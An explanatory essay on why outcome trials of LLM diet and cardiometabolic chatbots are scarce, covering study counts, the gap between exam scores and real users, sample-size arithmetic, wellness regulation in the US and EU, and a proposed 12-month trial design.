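Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, looked for studies of LLM chatbots in cardiometabolic care, which covers heart disease, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and obesity. They found 38 published between January 2020 and November 2025:

| Kind of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Technical work, such as prototypes and tests on invented patients | 19 |
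| Mixed methods, such as a user test with interviews | 7 |
| Randomised | 4 |
| Descriptive surveys or ratings | 4 |
| Not randomised, or checks of a system on outside data | 3 |
| Interviews or similar | 1 |

In some of the 19 studies that involved people, experts or volunteers only rated the chatbot's output. Ten of the 19 reported whether people liked the chatbot, four reported behaviour, and three reported physical or other health measures. One of those three was a pilot with 50 patients and no comparison group, and another had a single participant. The third was a Malaysian trial of ChatGPT with 160 adults. It was the only one of the four randomised studies to report either behaviour or physical health.

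The randomised studies had between 43 and 214 participants. Zhao and colleagues describe them as generally short and aimed at outcomes such as knowledge, intentions and satisfaction. One tested an avatar built on IBM's Watson Assistant, so it may not belong in a count of LLM trials. But the seven-week diet coaching trial is missing from the 38, probably because the search used names of medical conditions and the trial's abstract contains none. The true total is therefore somewhat higher, but a few more trials would make little difference.

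*Artificial intelligence in obesity management* screened 16,233 records and included 94. It describes the evidence on chatbots and generative tools as "substantially weaker" than the evidence on structured digital therapeutics, which are apps that deliver a fixed treatment programme. In one German trial, 164 adults with obesity received either usual care or Oviva Direkt, an app with photo meal logs, lessons, goals and automated feedback. After six months, the app group had lost 5.3 percent of their weight and the usual-care group 1.8 percent. Staff watched by video as participants weighed themselves on calibrated scales.

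The comparison is a bit unfair to chatbots, because nobody tested an AI component of Oviva separately and the results may come from the programme as a whole. But it shows that researchers can run a decent weight-loss trial of an app.

They have also run trials of chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 19 trials in which chatbots produced small to moderate improvements in diet quality and physical activity. Most of these chatbots seem to have been older, scripted ones. An earlier review of nine studies, four of them randomised, found them too short and small to support conclusions about diet or weight.

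Mental health research has the same gap. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health, of which 83 percent had no human participants and only three were controlled trials.

### Exams and ratings are quick

*Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* tested four models on 36 invented patients with cirrhosis, and three reviewers scored each of the 144 answers. Because the study involved no real patients, it needed no ethics committee approval or consent. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had to recruit 87 people, check their food diaries every day for seven weeks, and give about €5,200 in vouchers to the 81 who finished.

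Chatbot design also affects what researchers measure. In 30 of the 38 systems that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the chatbot told people how to do something, such as prepare healthier meals. Only three included goal setting or planning. If a chatbot mainly explains things, grading its explanations looks like a sufficient test.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that cheap tests did not predict what happens with real users, so such tests are not good enough. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home.

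When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than people who had no model. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions, but fewer than 20 percent of the people using it got the scenario right.

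Bean and colleagues then tested LLMs playing patients as a cheaper substitute for people. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results were only weakly related to the people's results. The researchers closely read 30 of the conversations with people, and in 16 the person's first message left out information the model needed. The study used 2024 models and the task was diagnosis, so the size of the gap may not carry over to diet advice in 2026. Missing information is probably still a problem there, since people asking about food leave things out too.

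### Which chatbots researchers feel able to test

Li and colleagues judged that nobody would allow a trial with an open-ended chatbot, but they don't report that a committee refused one. The University of Aberdeen and ethics advisers at Charles University approved the restricted bot, which couldn't answer general questions or suggest meals.

Ethics rules don't rule out every trial of ChatGPT, since researchers in Malaysia ran one and Texas Tech University has registered another. But the Texas Tech trial excludes people with chronic illnesses, and a professional may check the advice. Researchers make a chatbot acceptable by limiting what it says or who can use it, and each limit makes the trial less like ordinary use of ChatGPT for diet advice.

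Bean and colleagues avoided the problem by using invented illnesses, so people could talk freely to ordinary models without risking their own health. A diet version of the study might ask people to use a chatbot to plan a day's food for a fictional man with kidney disease, and then have a dietitian check the plan. This would test whether people can get safe advice from a chatbot, but not whether they would follow it for six months.

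### Models change faster than trials

Li and colleagues published their trial more than a year after it ended. Even *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, which had no participants, tested models in March 2026 and came out in late September. A trial with six months of enrolment, a year of follow-up and six months of analysis would report on a chatbot two years after the trial began.

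A positive result can still be useful after the model tested is out of date. If a 2024 model had helped people lose weight, a 2026 model would probably help at least as much. A negative result loses more of its value, because anyone can reply that the new model is better, and only another trial could show otherwise. Newer models aren't always better, though. GPT-5.1's carbohydrate estimates varied more with the camera angle than GPT-4o's.

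Models can also change during a trial. Li and colleagues knew when they had replaced their counselling model, but researchers who test a commercial chatbot may see its answers shift, as ChatGPT's fasting menus did, without knowing whether the model has changed.

Poor record-keeping makes this worse. Zhao and colleagues found that only 13 of the 38 studies they reviewed gave their full prompts, and they compare this to a drug trial that doesn't disclose the compound or the dose. Without a record of the model version and the prompts, nobody can repeat a trial or work out whether its result still applies.

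### Diet is slow to change and hard to measure

Most diet studies rely on what people say they ate. People forget snacks and guess portions, and a supportive chatbot may also change how honestly they report.

Large errors in self-reported figures can also go unnoticed. A one-week study of an eating app in Singapore reported that physical activity rose by about 1,289 MET-minutes a day. MET-minutes weight each minute of activity by its intensity. Walking counts as 3.3 a minute, so this rise would equal six and a half extra hours of walking a day. The obesity reviewers point out that the questionnaire normally gives weekly totals.

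Weight and blood tests are more reliable but respond slowly. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, so a seven-week trial would end before HbA1c fully reflected any change. A Korean trial of a digital platform with AI food recognition followed 294 adults with type 2 diabetes for 48 weeks. By week 24, HbA1c had fallen by 0.06 percentage points with routine care, 0.32 with the platform, and 0.49 when staff feedback and some glucose monitoring were added. Funding for a small research project rarely covers a trial that long, and Li and colleagues chose seven weeks partly because of their funding.

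### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the treatment works as well as they assume. For two equal groups and the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Halving *d* quadruples the number of people needed.

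The Oviva trial helps turn these numbers into kilograms. Its difference of 3.53 percent of body weight was 0.80 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 4.4 percent, or 4 kg for someone who weighs 90 kg:

| Difference in standard deviations | Weight difference for a 90 kg person | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 3.0 kg | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 kg | 63 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 kg | 174 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 kg | 392 |
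| 0.1 | 0.4 kg | 1,570 |

The seven-week trial had about 27 people per group, which gave it 80 percent power to detect only differences of roughly 0.76 standard deviations or more. Its weekly measurements would have raised the power slightly, since this calculation assumes one result per person. If an LLM coach had as large an effect as Oviva, 25 people per group would be enough to detect it.

A chatbot's effect is likely to be much smaller. Automated messages alone typically reduce body weight by 1 to 2 percent, according to Huang and colleagues. Detecting a 2 percent difference would take about 76 people per group, and detecting a 1 percent difference would take about 305.

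People also drop out. The Oviva trial kept 76 percent of its participants for six months. At that rate, a three-group trial that needed 392 people per group at the end would have to enrol about 516 per group, or roughly 1,550 in total. That is 19 times the number who finished the seven-week trial.

### Diet apps don't need proof

A company that is careful about what it promises can generally sell a diet chatbot without first paying for the trials that a new drug would require.

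In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under its January 2026 guidance, *General Wellness*, claims that a product encourages healthy eating or helps with weight-loss goals count as general wellness claims. One example is software that records what people eat for weight management and alerts them to unhealthy eating, which the FDA doesn't treat as a device. The FDA adds that inclusion under the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

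The same software could fall under device rules if its maker described it differently. An app that "helps you reach a healthy weight" is a wellness product, but one that claims to treat obesity or anorexia falls outside the wellness policy. The maker can mention some diseases and stay within the policy, for example by claiming that a balanced diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes.

These rules don't fit general chatbots well. None of the FDA's nine examples is a chatbot. The FDA's document excludes products that give treatment guidance, though it does so in a passage mainly about sensors. A chatbot that sets a potassium limit for someone with kidney disease arguably gives such guidance. But the policy depends heavily on the maker's intended use, and a company can say its chatbot is meant for general questions.

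The EU also excludes software intended for "life-style and well-being purposes" from its medical device rules, according to recital 19 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), as quoted in CMS's *Digital Health*. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of member state representatives, published its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. Under this guidance, whether software is a medical device depends on the maker's stated purpose, so a chatbot doesn't become one just because its advice could hurt someone. Makers that claim a medical purpose need clinical evidence for it. The regulation is still in force, but the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules in December 2025.

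The EU's AI Act is unlikely to prompt more outcome studies soon. Amendments now in force delay the duties for many high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. These duties wouldn't apply to a wellness chatbot that isn't a medical device.

Money probably explains part of the difference in outcome evidence between Oviva and the chatbots. Germany's public health insurers pay for health apps on an approved list, and makers have to show a benefit to stay on it. A company that sells subscriptions directly to the public doesn't have that reason to pay for a trial, and it risks a disappointing result.

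### A trial that would answer the question

A trial could randomly assign adults who want to lose weight, some of them with type 2 diabetes, to see a dietitian, use a chatbot or get a leaflet. Comparing the chatbot group with the dietitian group would show how far the chatbot falls short of professional care, and comparing it with the leaflet group would show whether the chatbot beats very little help. The chatbot should be the version that anyone can open, without a special prompt or a professional correcting it.

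Zhao and colleagues also want trials that compare an LLM with a scripted bot, as Li and colleagues did. That design shows what the LLM adds, which matters to developers. But someone deciding whether to ask ChatGPT or wait for an appointment needs a trial that compares the LLM with a dietitian.

Researchers would struggle to keep the leaflet group away from chatbots, since perhaps 10 to 20 percent of adults already use them for diet advice. If 20 percent of the leaflet group used one and only 60 percent of the chatbot group did, the measured difference would shrink to 40 percent of the chatbot's real effect. A real effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be measured as 0.08, and the trial would need about 2,450 people per group instead of 392. Researchers could reduce the problem by recruiting people who don't yet use chatbots for food, although they may also benefit less from them.

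The main outcome should be weight after 12 months, measured on supervised scales as in the Oviva trial, with HbA1c for the people with diabetes. Naming it in advance would avoid having to interpret two significant results out of 33. Interviewers could also phone people without warning on several days and ask what they had eaten in the past 24 hours. These recalls are self-reports, but they are harder to prepare for than a diary and don't depend on people remembering to log their meals. A short monthly wellbeing questionnaire would show whether people were losing weight but feeling worse.

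Researchers would need to screen everyone for eating disorders before the trial and again during it, and refer anyone who screened positive. Screening protects participants but excludes the people chatbot advice is most likely to hurt, so a good safety record in the trial wouldn't apply to them. Researchers would also need to log harmful advice and injuries as they happen. Almost none of the 38 studies reported systematic logging.

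The trial would need a rule for model updates. The researchers would fix the model version if possible. Otherwise, they would record each change, run the same safety questions before and after it, and pause the chatbot group if the answers got worse. Enrolling all three groups throughout the trial would keep the comparison fair, because people who joined in the same month would face the same circumstances in every group. The researchers could then check whether the chatbot's effect differed between versions.

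### Whether to wait for it

Faster, less perfect studies might do more good than long trials, because people are already asking chatbots about health. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults did so at least once a month. A trial that started now would report in about two years. By then, millions would have followed the chatbot's advice and most people would have stopped using it.

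Observational studies are good for finding bad advice. With users' permission, a company could search its records for conversations in which someone mentions kidney disease and count how often the reply recommends a potassium salt substitute. This count would cover far more people than any trial, include people whom trials exclude, and be easy to repeat after each model update.

These studies are much worse at showing benefit. A study of Lark, an automated coaching app, found an average weight loss of 2.4 percent over about 15 weeks, but it included only 70 people who had kept using the app and entered their own weights. People who were gaining weight had reason to stop using it. Data from millions of chatbot users would have the same bias.

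Staged testing is a better compromise. Researchers could start with invented cases and real users, as Bean and colleagues did, and drop any chatbot that people can't use safely. They could then run trials of a few weeks with food recalls, and save the year-long trial for a system that had passed both stages. Short-term results can mislead, as the AI programme's higher completion rate would have done in the diabetes prevention trial, so researchers should use short trials only to choose which systems to study further.

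Trials can also enrol patients quickly. In Kenya, 16 clinics randomly assigned their clinical officers to work with or without an LLM assistant, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months and checked on them after 14 days. A weight-loss service or health insurer could similarly offer a chatbot to a random half of its new members, whose weight it already records, though it would still have to wait months for the results.

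The Kenyan trial was inconclusive despite its size because treatment failure was rare, at about 2 percent of patients in each group, and rare events provide little information per patient. The LLM's effect could plausibly have been anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 percent increase. A diet trial that measured weight could yield more information from a tenth as many people, because everyone who is weighed contributes a measurement.
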